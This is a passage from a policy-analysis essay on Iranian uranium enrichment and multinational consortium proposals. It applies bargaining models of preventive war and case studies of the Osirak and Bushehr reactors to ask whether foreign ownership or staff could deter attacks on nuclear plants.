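The Arms Control Association considers zero enrichment unnecessary and unattainable. The association's Daryl Kimball points to the JCPOA, which effectively blocked Iran's path to a bomb while allowing some enrichment. On this view, Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60% resulted from abandoning those limits, so Washington should restore limits and inspections.

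Hecker and Milani could accept much of this history and still think that Iran should stop enriching. Stopping could be a wise choice for Iran even if the United States would be unwise to demand it under threat of bombing. Iranian leaders who might give up centrifuges for their own reasons would find it much harder to do so as a surrender.

The claim that zero enrichment is unattainable needs some qualification after February 2026. Iran seems to have been willing to stop enriching for up to three years, and Kimball himself recommended a suspension of several years, since Iran's current power needs did not require enrichment. But Iran refused to make the halt permanent. The practical disagreement was therefore about what would happen after the suspension, and an agreement could have left much of that to later negotiators.

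Force had not closed the gap either. Kimball warned before the war that another attack would strengthen the Iranians who thought only a bomb could protect them. In November, according to The Jerusalem Post, The New York Times reported that a growing number of clerics and officials were pressing their leaders to drop the pledge not to build one. This fits Kimball's prediction, though the war had also killed Khamenei, whose religious ruling had forbidden nuclear weapons.

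By then some American officials thought they could do without an agreement. According to RFE/RL, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 10 November that economic pressure was so devastating that major combat operations were unnecessary for the moment. Damaged plants and a blockade may keep Iran from enriching on any scale, but without inspectors nobody outside Iran can confirm that it has stopped, and pressure alone does not show where the 60% uranium is.

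### Where a consortium would fit

Under Kimball's own proposal, Iran would stop enrichment for several years, let inspectors back in, and account for its uranium and centrifuge workshops. After the suspension, it could make a limited number of centrifuges and enrich to a low level as part of a fuel consortium with Gulf states. Washington would immediately recognise Iran's right to peaceful nuclear energy.

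This would give the United States a period of zero enrichment and Iran a way to resume enrichment later. The six powers made a similar offer in June 2006, suggesting that Iran might resume enrichment after a moratorium. Kimball's version adds partners who would have a say in how enrichment resumed. A supporter of permanent zero enrichment could still object that Iran would have a lawful reason to keep its centrifuge engineers employed during the suspension and would return to enrichment with better machines.

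The 2 February formula of zero enrichment under a consortium is closer to Hecker and Milani. If the plant were outside Iran, Iranians would own part of it and receive its fuel but run no centrifuges at home. Most of the safety would come from having no centrifuges in Iran, and the shareholding would mainly make that easier for Tehran to accept. The strikes may have slightly reduced what Iran would give up by agreeing to such a site. In 2025 it would have had to abandon working halls at Natanz and Fordow, but now it would have to pay for a new plant or major repairs wherever it enriched.

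Kimball also wanted Trump to guarantee that the United States would not attack again, and to pledge not to support Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear or military sites. The pledge would hold as long as Iran and its allied militias did not attack Israel, inspectors could do their work and Iran met its safeguards obligations. Iran had reportedly asked Russia for security assurances in 2006 without getting any. By 2026 it had been attacked twice during negotiations, which would have made an American promise more valuable to it but harder to believe.

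Potential partners had their own reasons to hesitate. During the war, Iran fired missiles and drones at American bases in the region and restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, on which its Gulf neighbours depend for their exports. Even before the war, Saudi Arabia's defence minister had reportedly warned American officials of the risks of not attacking Iran. A Saudi government that held that view might still buy a share in a plant in Oman, to get fuel and observe Iran's engineers, but it would have far less reason to put money and staff into one at Natanz.

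## Why states attack feared programmes and what joint ownership changes

Israel and the United States twice attacked Iran while Iranian negotiators were still making offers. Whether a consortium could have prevented either attack depends on why a government would start a war over a bomb its rival has not built. War destroys things both sides value, so almost every dispute should have a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Political scientists have spent thirty years explaining why governments sometimes fail to reach one, and disputes over enrichment programmes fit their explanation well.

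### A promise that nobody can enforce

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, traces preventive war to a commitment problem: a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise not to use its later strength. Suppose that country A is growing stronger relative to country B. In each period A makes a demand, and B either accepts it or fights. A would win a war with probability p₁ today and with a higher probability, p₂, from the next period on. Once A is stronger, it will demand as much as B would give up to avoid fighting. A might sincerely promise today to ask for less, but no court or police force could hold it to that. B does better to attack at once if

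δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here c measures the losses B suffers from fighting, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much B cares about the next period compared with this one. If B cares a lot about the future, δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is close to 0, so even a small expected rise in A's power can cause a war.

That makes war look too easy. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that in a related model of Fearon's the cost of fighting becomes trivial beside an endless stream of later gains. Powell assumes instead that war permanently destroys a fraction d of whatever the two countries are disputing. If both care enough about the future, B is then sure to prefer war when

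Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in A's chance of winning. If war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, B attacks over a rise of slightly more than 11 percentage points. If war would destroy three-tenths, the rise has to be about 43 points. A country that gains strength gradually can make up for each step with a concession, so it takes a large and rapid shift in power to cause a war.

In both models, B fears the peace it would have to accept later, and it need not expect an attack. Israel could therefore have had reason to strike even if it was sure that Iran would never use a bomb, because a nuclear-armed Iran could have backed its allied militias with less fear of retaliation. Friendlier intentions in Tehran would not remove the problem, because greater strength would itself tempt Iran to demand more. Fearon does not deny that intentions matter, but in his model war can break out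 even between governments that understand each other perfectly.

Fearon also argues that a rising country can avoid an attack by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, much as European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains. Shared enrichment is a transfer of this kind, but he adds that the transfer must be reliable. Shares in a plant at Natanz would give foreigners legal title and profits while the machines stayed within reach of Iranian soldiers. The Princeton group's plan for a plant in Oman would have moved the machines out of Iran as well, though no scheme could have taken away what Iranian engineers know.

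If Powell is right about large, rapid shifts, a plant's size matters as much as its ownership. A host that could seize a plant and have a bomb's worth of uranium within days would change the balance of power suddenly. If it needed a year, others would have time to respond while it was still weak. American negotiators seem to have reasoned this way about the JCPOA. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025), a study of threats against four nuclear programmes, explains that they chose a breakout time of one year because they thought it long enough to detect and destroy a secret attempt to build a weapon.

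### Striking on suspicion

If Israel and the United States could see everything Iran did, they could threaten to attack when it began building a bomb, and Iran would have no reason to begin. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) shows that this threat keeps the peace as long as military investment is perfectly visible. But a country that can invest in secret may hope to present its rivals with a finished weapon. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is building one.

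Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model how the decision to attack develops over time. One country works towards a bomb while another, which can observe the programme only imperfectly, waits until success seems imminent and then attacks. The programme's advances and the watcher's discovery of them depend on chance, so a bomb can come as a surprise and a preventive war can turn out to be a mistake. They also conclude that better monitoring, or measures that slow a programme down, may encourage countries to seek the bomb. Their reasoning probably applies to a consortium too. If foreign engineers at Natanz made Israel confident that it would be warned, Israel could wait longer, and Iran could bring its programme closer to a weapon before anyone acted.

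Israel's attack in June 2025 fits this pattern only in part. Iran could have had the material for a bomb within days, but American intelligence thought Iran would need at least a year before it could build one, according to Defense Priorities, a Washington group that favours military restraint. By that estimate, Israel struck early. It may have had different information or struck because Iran's air defences and allies were unusually weak.

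Inspections have not reliably prevented attacks. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* covers more than ten military strikes on nuclear programmes, and many of the programmes it studies were officially peaceful and under IAEA safeguards.

### What inspectors might give away

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that a government with nothing to hide might still refuse to open everything to inspectors, because inspectors who can confirm that a military base contains no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore has to let one side catch cheating without revealing so much that this side would rather use what it learns to attack. If catching cheating requires revealing that much, no agreement can work. Coe and Vaynman show that without this conflict a deal would always be possible, however strongly a country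 was tempted to cheat, because the country could open up until cheating was pointless.

The main example is Iraq. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but it still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his Special Security Office, which had hidden the programmes and also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The Americans later captured tapes of Saddam discussing this danger with his officials. Senior officials in Washington mostly took his resistance as proof that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

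Coe and Vaynman see the same conflict behind the JCPOA. Iran accepted close monitoring of its reactors and centrifuge plants, where inspectors would learn little else of military use, but the deal did not provide for monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon. The American analyst Austin Long had spent much of a decade assessing military options against Iran when he wrote *If you really want to bomb Iran, take the deal* (Good Authority, 2015). According to a summary by the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies, he thought the agreement would make military action more effective. When Iran shut inspectors out of the sites bombed in 2025, von Hippel and Mousavian presumed that it feared the United States and Israel would use the inspectors' findings to choose targets.

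A jointly owned plant would work best where monitoring conflicts least with Iran's need for military secrecy. An enrichment hall is large and does one thing, so resident foreigners could watch it closely without learning much about Iran's missiles or its leaders' bodyguards. Because they would see little outside the hall, they would also add little to the search for a secret plant. That search leads to military sites, where Iran would have most to lose by letting foreigners in.

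Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral monitor could ease the problem by reporting only whether a country is complying, if both sides trust it. Staff from partner countries might do this, but the obvious partners would satisfy one side much more than the other. Iran would expect staff from Saudi Arabia and the other Gulf states that host American forces to pass information to American planners, while Israel would expect Russian engineers to side with Iran. Oman, which Iran and the United States had both accepted as a mediator, might come closest to satisfying both sides.

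### A rule for deciding whether to strike

A simple rule helps to show which of these considerations would affect a decision to attack. Let q be the chance that Iran gets a bomb if nobody attacks, s the chance that it gets one anyway after a strike, L the loss that an Iranian bomb would cause the attacker, and C the cost of striking, including Iranian retaliation. Doing nothing has an expected cost of qL. Striking has an expected cost of sL + C. A government that compares the two will strike if

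(q − s)L > C

The left-hand side is the part of the danger that bombing can remove. All the numbers in the table are invented, with L fixed at 100.

| Situation | q | s | (q − s)L | C | Strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.40 | 0.20 | 20 | 15 | Yes |
| A consortium that the attacker trusts | 0.30 | 0.20 | 10 | 15 | No |
| A consortium, but the attacker expects Iran to use a secret plant | 0.40 | 0.20 | 20 | 15 | Yes |
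| The same, with a higher cost of striking | 0.40 | 0.20 | 20 | 25 | No |
| The same suspicion, but bombs would do little about the secret plant | 0.40 | 0.35 | 5 | 15 | No |

In this example, a consortium has to bring the attacker's own estimate of q below 0.35, which it can do even if a bomb remains possible. If Israel thinks that Iran would build its bomb at a hidden site whatever happened at Natanz, the joint plant leaves that estimate at 0.40. Israel would then hold back only if a strike looked less useful or seemed likely to bring worse consequences for Israel.

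The last row complicates this, because an attacker cannot bomb a secret plant it cannot find. Suspicion of a covert path therefore weakens the case for bombing the declared sites, but it may strengthen the case for a wider war. An attacker that cannot find the centrifuges can still try to lower s by killing the people who would run them or by bringing down the government that would give the order. Israel killed nuclear scientists in June 2025, and the opening strikes of 2026 killed Iran's Supreme Leader. These killings are what one would expect from an attacker that did not trust bombs to reach every centrifuge, though other motives could also explain them.

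The rule also treats the choice as strike or never strike, while a real government can wait. Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that there is a 0.4 chance that Iran will one day try to build a bomb, and that a strike launched after a timely warning would halve its chance of success. Striking today costs 20 + 15 = 35 in expectation. If w is the chance of a timely warning, waiting costs

0.4 × [w(15 + 50) + (1 − w) × 100] = 40 − 14w

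Waiting gives the attacker a smaller expected loss than striking now once w, the probability of a warning, is above about 0.36. Foreign staff in the plant could therefore prevent an attack without making an Iranian bomb less likely, just by making the attacker willing to wait. But this works only if the attacker would lose about as much from a later strike as from one today. If the loss from a later strike rose to 45, the expected loss from waiting would be 40 − 2w, which is more than the 35 from striking now even if a warning were certain. Israel was in something like this position in June 2025, when its officials thought Iran would be harder to attack once it had repaired its air defences.

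Estimates of s are no more certain than estimates of q. Just Security, an American law and policy site, cites studies which found that peacetime attacks on nuclear facilities delayed programmes modestly and wartime attacks mostly failed. The chance of a bomb after a strike depends on how much equipment survives and how badly the government then wants one. If the attack makes the government more determined, s could rise from 0.20 to 0.30, and the strike in the first row of the table would no longer be worthwhile.

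### Capability, intention and warning

A consortium could lower q in several ways, most of which depend on where the plant is. Putting it in Oman would remove machines that Iran could otherwise seize. In Iran, a small plant with no stock of enriched uranium would at least slow a seizure, but a large one could raise q.

Intentions are harder to change, but they affect how governments judge the same technology. Washington evidently expects less harm from its friends' centrifuges than from Iran's. Von Hippel and Mousavian note that Trump promised to help South Korea and Saudi Arabia obtain enrichment plants while he was fighting a war over Iran's. Yet 76% of South Koreans in a May 2025 poll wanted their country to have nuclear weapons, and the Saudi crown prince said in 2018 that his country would build a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did.

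Joint ownership might make Iran's intentions easier to read, though not friendlier, since expelling its partners would signal a change of plan. Christopher Ford, an American official responsible for non-proliferation in Trump's first term, argued in New Paradigms Forum's *Towards a Successful, Comprehensive, and Enduring Negotiated Solution with Iran* that Iran had hidden away its old weapons research, perhaps to resume it when the JCPOA's limits ended. He concluded that a future agreement must leave Iran unable to produce any material for a bomb. Iran's concealment is good evidence that it wanted to keep the option of a weapon. This is a strong argument against a joint plant on Iranian soil, but a much weaker one against a plant abroad, which would meet most of Ford's condition if Iran gave up its own centrifuges.

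The clearest benefit that shared operation adds is early warning, at least for the declared plant. The warning helps only if a potential attacker receives and believes it.

### Motives that a nuclear agreement leaves in place

Missiles, allied militias and hostility to the Iranian government were also reasons for war, and no enrichment company could have removed them. They fit into the rule as a further term. If M is the value that an attacker places on destroying missiles, weakening militias or toppling the government, it will strike when

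(q − s)L + M > C

With the invented numbers for a trusted consortium, bombing would remove a danger worth 10 but bring losses of 15, so a state would not attack. If M is also 10, the total gain from bombing is 20 and the state attacks, even though the consortium has worked as its designers intended.

Motives beyond the nuclear programme seem to have been strong in 2026, when Netanyahu expected the war to bring down the Iranian government. The Jerusalem Post described Israel as opposing any deal that would allow enrichment later, and as possibly still needing to strike Iran's missiles alone. These motives have been no easier to negotiate over. According to a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in the later talks of 2026 Trump had conceded that Iran could have a missile programme, and Iran would not discuss the militias.

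Governments fear Iran's missiles partly because they could carry nuclear warheads, and would have less reason to fear them if they no longer expected Iran to have such warheads. Iran also relies on its missiles to deter attack, so they raise C in the rule. An attacker that wants to keep C low in case it decides to bomb enrichment plants later therefore has a reason to destroy the missiles now. A consortium that greatly reduced the nuclear danger would weaken both reasons for attacking the missiles, but Israel would still have to worry about conventional missiles that can reach its cities.

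Powell describes another motive for war that does not depend on a sudden shift in power. A country may fight because defending against a threat permanently would cost more than trying once to remove it. Israel and the United States have spent decades monitoring, sanctioning and preparing to bomb Iran's programme. Shared ownership could have reduced the cost of monitoring, since partners would have done some of it and fuel sales might have covered part of the expense. It would have saved much less on defence against missiles and militias.

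### Israel outside every agreement

No proposal made Israel a shareholder in a plant that Iran would own or use. The regional plans proposed by the Princeton group and by Zarif included Israel only as a country that would disarm. Israel would have had no seat on the board, no staff in the plant and no vote on adding centrifuges, so it would have had to take reassurance from other countries' ownership.

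There are practical reasons why it might not. French or Emirati engineers would report to their own governments, which might hesitate to accuse Iran if their money and staff were at risk. Israel would hear of a suspicious change late or not at all, unless a partner chose to tell it. The United Arab Emirates, which established diplomatic relations with Israel in 2020, would have been a more useful partner here than Saudi Arabia or Russia. Even with a prompt and honest report, Israel would depend on others for a judgement it has always insisted on making itself.

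Excluding Israel also left Iran without a promise from the country most likely to attack it. Jake Sullivan, who negotiated with Iran for the Obama administration, told Pauly in an interview that the Iranians wanted an American assurance against attack and, he believed, some wording that covered Israel. Pauly counts this problem among the usual reasons threats fail, because a government with several enemies has little reason to give in to one if another may attack anyway. He recommends that the country making the threat show that it can control its allies. International Policy Digest noted that the memorandum Trump signed in June 2026 did not include Israel either.

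The United States could have influenced Israel's decision to attack even if Israel had not signed the agreement. Israel had no conventional bomb that could destroy Fordow, so an attack without American help would have left s higher. If Washington had also withheld intelligence and help against Iranian missiles, C would have been higher too. An agreement that truly bound the United States might therefore have restrained Israel, and this is the strongest argument that a scheme without Israel could have worked. The evidence that the United States could control Israel is mixed. Trump warned Netanyahu in May 2025 not to disrupt the talks, but Israel attacked in June without waiting for American bombers, which joined nine days later. An Israeli government that expected the United States to join again would have discounted an American warning.

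Responsible Statecraft argued after the June strikes that a regional consortium would give Iran some protection from unilateral attack and make the Gulf states guarantors of the deal. It conceded that accepting enrichment in Iran would cause a diplomatic crisis between Washington and Israel. The Gulf states could have made an attack politically harder, especially if their own people were in the plant, but they could not have stopped Israeli aircraft and had not offered to try.

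### Did the threat of force produce the offers?

Supporters of a consortium present it as an alternative to bombing. Their opponents can reply that Iran offered to share its programme only because others threatened to bomb it. A second model by Bas and Coe, published in 2018, gives this reply some support. In the model, a deal to stop a nuclear programme is possible only if there would be costly conflict without the deal, because a country that faced no conflict would have nothing to gain by stopping.

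Pauly's history of the JCPOA supports the same conclusion. In 2009 President Barack Obama set threats aside, recorded a friendly message for the Iranian new year and wrote twice to Khamenei, who did not answer his request for direct talks. From 2010 the United States and Europe imposed much harsher sanctions. Iranian crude oil exports fell by half between 2011 and 2013, and the economy shrank by 9% between 2012 and 2014. The United States also openly moved aircraft to the region and made it known that it had a bomb for use against Fordow. Secret talks began in Oman in the summer of 2012 and led to an interim agreement in November 2013.

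Sanctions, military threats and concessions all came within a few years, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. In August 2013 Washington offered to consider limited enrichment in Iran, and by then Iran had elected a president who had campaigned on sanctions relief. By the three counts Pauly cites, American threats have succeeded between 18% and 31% of the time. He argues that threats work only when the target believes it can avoid punishment by giving in, and that Iran lacked this assurance under President George W. Bush. When Lavrov suggested that the six powers should be ready to give Iran security guarantees, the White House answered the same day that it was not considering them.

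Iran's consortium offers are weaker evidence that threats work. Ahmadinejad invited foreign partners in September 2005, before the Security Council had imposed any sanctions, and Iran proposed consortiums again in 2008. Iran was under pressure in both years, with American troops occupying Iraq next door and officials in Washington repeating that all options were open, but its interest in partners predates Trump's 2025 deadline. The threat seems to have had more effect on the terms Iran offered. In February 2026, with an American fleet nearby, Iranian officials spoke of pausing enrichment for up to three years, which they had refused to do in 2025. The ruin of Iran's enrichment plants could also explain this change, because a pause would then give up little.

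In Bas and Coe's second model, deals are most likely when a programme is either rudimentary or close to success, and the later deals have to be more generous. This may explain why pressure can make an early agreement harder, since a country that expects a generous late offer will refuse a modest early one. In 2005 the Europeans offered Iran fuel in return for giving up enrichment, and ten years later the six powers let it run 5,060 centrifuges. Advice to wait would have looked sound in Iran in 2015, but much less so in 2025.

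### What the attacks did to the case for a consortium

Threatening force may have improved Iran's offers, but using it seems to have made them worse. By November 2026 Iran was refusing to send any enriched uranium abroad and had put conditions on even discussing its programme. After two attacks during negotiations, it had little reason to think concessions would protect it. Von Hippel and Mousavian add that on 7 April Trump threatened to destroy Iran's "civilization", and that any country facing such a threat would want its own deterrent. After the June 2025 strikes, Just Security predicted that Iranians who favoured a bomb would very likely have the upper hand for decades.

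Supporters of the strikes reply that a stronger wish for a bomb matters less if the country lacks the means to build one. Iran lost most of its enrichment capacity, and Israel could strike again whenever it saw rebuilding. Both points are reasonable while intelligence remains good. But the attacks ended the inspections that would have shown what Iran was doing with its 60% uranium. In Debs and Monteiro's account, when nobody can see a programme, one state is tempted to build in secret and its rival to strike on suspicion. As of December 2026, nobody outside Iran could say whether the war had made an Iranian bomb more or less likely.

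A consortium alone could not have prevented the attack of June 2025, because its plant would have taken years to build and Israel would have faced the same centrifuges and uranium in the meantime. The interim terms of 31 May could have helped sooner by idling the underground plants, provided that Iran also diluted or exported its uranium enriched to 60%. If the United States and Iran had signed such terms before 13 June, Trump would have had his own agreement to defend and good reason not to help Israel. That would probably have delayed the attack, though Israel might still have struck alone.

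One of the earlier plans might have worked better. In 2008 Iran had no uranium enriched to 60%, far fewer experienced operators and only about 3,000 centrifuges, so foreign managers at Natanz would have seen most of the programme. But the plan would have had to survive several changes of government in Washington and Tehran, and an American president abandoned the JCPOA less than three years after it was concluded.

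The 2026 war would have been much harder to prevent. Israel and the United States attacked the day after the Omani mediator announced pledges on 27 February that, if Iran had kept them, would have lowered the chance of a bomb more than most of the consortium plans promised to.

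## Foreign staff and owners as protection from attack

Some supporters of a consortium hoped that foreign partners would protect Iran from attack, because a government might hesitate to bomb a plant where other countries' citizens worked and in which other countries had invested. Since nobody built such a plant, the nearest evidence comes from two reactors that foreigners built and helped to staff, Osirak in Iraq and Bushehr in Iran. Each host country owned its reactor, so the two cases are better evidence about foreign workers than about foreign shareholders.

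### Osirak, 1981

Iraq asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France refused, and in 1975 agreed to supply a 70-megawatt research reactor much less suited to making plutonium, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, still called the purchase the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. French technicians worked at the reactor continuously and filed daily reports, and Iraq had agreed to let them inspect the site until 1989. France also supplied the fuel.

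The French role did not protect the project even before 1981. In April 1979 Israeli agents set off explosions at a factory in France, damaging the reactor cores awaiting shipment. Iran bombed the reactor site in Iraq in 1980, early in the war between the two countries. Iraq then kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months, but some of the French technicians stayed.

On Sunday 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in under two minutes. The Israeli government's *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* gives two reasons for the timing. Israel expected the reactor to start up in July or September, and bombing it after that would have spread lethal fallout over Baghdad. Israel chose a Sunday because it assumed the 100 to 150 foreign experts would be away.

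Most of the French technicians were away from Iraq's nuclear reactor when Israel attacked it on June 7, 1981. *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor, June 7, 1981* (Kroeger, 1981) describes one technician sitting on a café terrace a three-minute jog from the dome. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the French had worked that Sunday but most had already finished for the day. The raid killed at least ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to The Independent (2021). Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, claimed that the French technicians had arranged a meeting away from the site and had begged the man who died to stay away from the reactor, which would mean they knew of the raid in advance. But a former weapons inspector who once wrote with Hamza concluded that he had begun to exaggerate.

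The foreign staff therefore affected the timing of Israel's attack but did not prevent it. Israel also faced a deadline, because the reactor would soon start up and radiation would then make it too dangerous to bomb. A consortium could create a similar deadline in Iran. If Israel believed that it could not bomb a plant full of foreign engineers, it would have a reason to strike before they arrived.

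The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's raid, and the IAEA's General Conference suspended Israel's technical cooperation privileges, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The United States voted for the Council's resolution and held back six F-16s it had promised Israel, according to the Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak*. But Israel was penalized for bombing a reactor under international safeguards, and would probably have faced the same penalties even if no Frenchman had died. The raid killed a French citizen and destroyed a French-built reactor, yet France's prime minister stressed that it would not affect President François Mitterrand's planned visit to Israel.

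### Iraq's programme after the raid

Foreign staff at the reactor might have been more useful to Israel as observers than as a reason not to attack. Reiter calculates that to make the plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move radioactive uranium rods about 1,200 times in front of the French technicians. Iraq would also have used more fuel than normal research required, and France could have stopped supplying that fuel. The Independent reported that American documents declassified in 2021 strongly suggest the reactor's European builders had already contained Iraq's ambitions.

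The raid removed these observers without ending Iraq's interest in a bomb. Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Iraq had to take a slower and harder technical route, but ten years later it was almost able to build a weapon. Reiter reports that the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

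The two accounts differ on Iraq's earlier intentions. Reiter, relying on Hamza, writes that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979. Braut-Hegghammer found the political drive for a weapon before the raid "inconsistent at best", as quoted in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. If Reiter is right, Israel had more reason to fear an Iraqi bomb, though the French technicians would still have made it hard to carry out the order at the reactor.

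Defenders of the raid answer that Iraq had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991, and that losing the reactor forced it to start again with uranium enrichment. Braut-Hegghammer's finding about the slower route partly supports them. Reiter replies that Iraq could not have made much plutonium at Osirak without being caught, and that it still had not solved the problems of weapon design by 1991.

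### Bushehr in June 2025

A West German company began building the Bushehr power station in 1975 and left after the revolution. Russia's state nuclear corporation, Rosatom, finished the first reactor, which joined the grid in 2011, and is building two more beside it. When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, more than 200 Russian specialists were working at Bushehr, according to RBC-Ukraine.

Putin asked Israel and the United States to keep the Russian staff at Bushehr safe. He said on 20 June that Netanyahu had agreed and Trump had promised his support, so Russia was not evacuating anyone, according to TASS's *Russia got assurances from Netanyahu, Trump*. TASS is a Russian state agency and this is Putin's own account, but Israel's conduct was consistent with it. An Israeli military spokesman said on 19 June that Israel had struck Bushehr, but another official soon called the statement a mistake.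 There were no other reports of an attack on the plant during the June war.

The promise as Putin described it covered the staff, but Israel had another strong reason not to attack the reactor, which was the radiation an attack could release. In *IAEA Director General Grossi's Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran* (2025), Rafael Grossi told the Security Council that a direct hit could release a very large amount of radioactivity, and that cutting the plant's two power lines could melt the core. He warned that people as far as several hundred kilometres away might need to shelter, evacuate or take iodine. Governments in the region had telephoned him about the danger. Likhachev, the head of Rosatom, compared the possible result to Chernobyl, according to Iran International's *Israel denies Bushehr strike after Russia warns of nuclear catastrophe* (2025).

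### Bushehr in the war of 2026

The fighting in the second war came closer to the Bushehr reactor. About 700 of the plant's 3,000 workers were Russian, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia warns of nuclear disaster in Gulf following US airstrikes on Bushehr*. Rosatom took employees' children out before the fighting began and evacuated 94 more family members on the first day.

On 17 March a projectile destroyed a structure 350 metres from the working reactor at Bushehr. Rosatom had evacuated some 250 employees and relatives, but about 480 of its people were still there, according to World Nuclear News' *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*. Neither Russia nor Iran said who had fired the projectile (The Moscow Times, 2026). Another landed on the grounds a week later without causing damage, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster.

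On 4 April a fragment from another strike killed one of the plant's guards, and the blast damaged an auxiliary building. Nuclear Engineering International reports that buses carrying 198 Russian staff left for the Armenian border about twenty minutes later, in an evacuation Rosatom had planned before the strike. Rosatom said it would tell Israel and the United States the route and ask them not to attack it. A small group of volunteers stayed to help Iranian operators run the reactor. The IAEA counted this as the fourth incident at or near the plant during the war, and Grossi said two days later that the strikes "must stop".

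At the end of June Likhachev said the Russians would not return without a complete guarantee of their safety, according to the Russian state news service Vesti. The ceasefire collapsed soon afterwards. On 9 July an Iranian provincial official said an American strike had targeted the plant's perimeter, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran official says US strike targeted perimeter of nuclear plant* (2026). The next day Grossi said the IAEA had seen strikes only near the plant, according to Today.Az's *IAEA* (2026). Al Jazeera reported damage to the plant, but Iran's state broadcaster Press TV denied it in *No enemy strike hit Bushehr nuclear plant; media claims unfounded* (2026). Iran generally publicises attacks on its civilian sites, which makes the denial more believable, although it also had reason to avoid a panic.

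Likhachev later told Vesti that Rosatom had kept twenty people at Bushehr through the worst days. By 27 October, 135 employees were back, and in mid-November Rosatom planned to raise the number to 300, according to Press TV's *Rosatom to increase personnel at Iran’s Bushehr nuclear plant to 300* (2026).

### Radiation, fuel and Russia's power

Israel and the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, which had no foreign partner, and no confirmed strike hit the Bushehr reactor. On its face, this supports the idea that foreign staff deter attacks. The comparison looks different with other sites added:

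| Site | Foreign staff | Danger of a large radiation release | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | 100–150 French and Italian | No, not yet running | Israel destroyed it |
| Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, 2025 | None | No | Israel and the United States bombed them |
| Arak reactor, 2025 | None known | No, unfinished and without fuel | Israel hit it |
| Bushehr reactor, 2025–26 | About 20 to 700 Russians | Yes | No confirmed hit on the reactor, but several strikes nearby |
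| Darkhovin, July 2026 | None | No, little more than cleared earth | Iran reported an American strike |

The danger of radiation is consistent with every case in the table, but the presence of foreigners does not explain the attack on Osirak. Darkhovin is the least certain case. Iran is building a power reactor there on its own, after French and Chinese partners withdrew. The American military listed only military targets on the night of the claimed strike (Gambrell and Metz, 2026, *Iran claims U.S. hit its nuclear site*). If it did hit the site, it may have been attacking Iranian infrastructure in general, since it was also bombing bridges and electrical facilities.

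The risk of releasing radiation does not deter every attacker from striking a reactor. On 17 May 2026 a drone damaged an electrical installation at the UAE's working Barakah nuclear plant, which then needed its diesel generators for backup power, according to the IAEA (2026). That was close to the kind of accident Grossi had feared at Bushehr.

An enrichment plant would have much less of this protection. After Israel bombed Natanz, Grossi reported normal radiation levels outside the site. Uranium compounds had probably contaminated the inside, but the main hazard there was chemical, and workers could manage the radiation with respirators and similar equipment. Anyone planning to bomb a jointly owned centrifuge plant would have to worry about the foreigners in it but not about making a region uninhabitable.

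Israel and the United States also had little to gain from destroying Bushehr. Without centrifuges, Iran could not turn the reactor's Russian fuel into weapon-grade uranium, and it has no known plant for extracting plutonium from the spent fuel, which Russia is due to take back. Natanz and Fordow, by contrast, could enrich uranium to weapon grade. Under the earlier decision rule, even a small drawback could therefore have deterred an attack on Bushehr.

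Russia's power may also have mattered. Putin said he had relied on Russia's relations with Israel and its recovering relations with the United States, and few other governments could have obtained the same promises. But a powerful partner does not seem to be enough to prevent an attack when the attacker believes a plant will produce bombs. In 1981 Israel bombed a reactor that France was building in Iraq, even though France was a nuclear-armed permanent member of the Security Council.

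The two unfinished reactors at Bushehr might have helped distinguish between these explanations, since they have Russian builders and are not yet running, but they stand next to a working reactor, so a bomb aimed at them could cause the same disaster. The available cases suggest only that attackers will sometimes adjust their timing, or promise restraint, to avoid killing a partner's citizens. They do not show that foreign staff would have protected Natanz.

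### Staff and owners in a crisis

Foreign staff can protect a plant only while they are in it, and their governments have good reason to bring them home when an attack looks likely. Rosatom's withdrawal shows how quickly this can happen. Having hundreds of Russians at the plant did not prevent the strike 350 metres from the reactor in March. No hit on the reactor was confirmed after most of them had left, which suggests that their number did not protect it.

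An attacker can encourage foreign staff to leave by warning the partners privately, but Iran would notice them packing and could move its enriched uranium. Enough 60% uranium for one bomb weighs only a little over 40 kg, so a lorry could take it away in a night. Even foreign staff who leave may therefore help protect the uranium by depriving the attacker of surprise. They would give much less protection to the centrifuge halls, which Iran cannot move.

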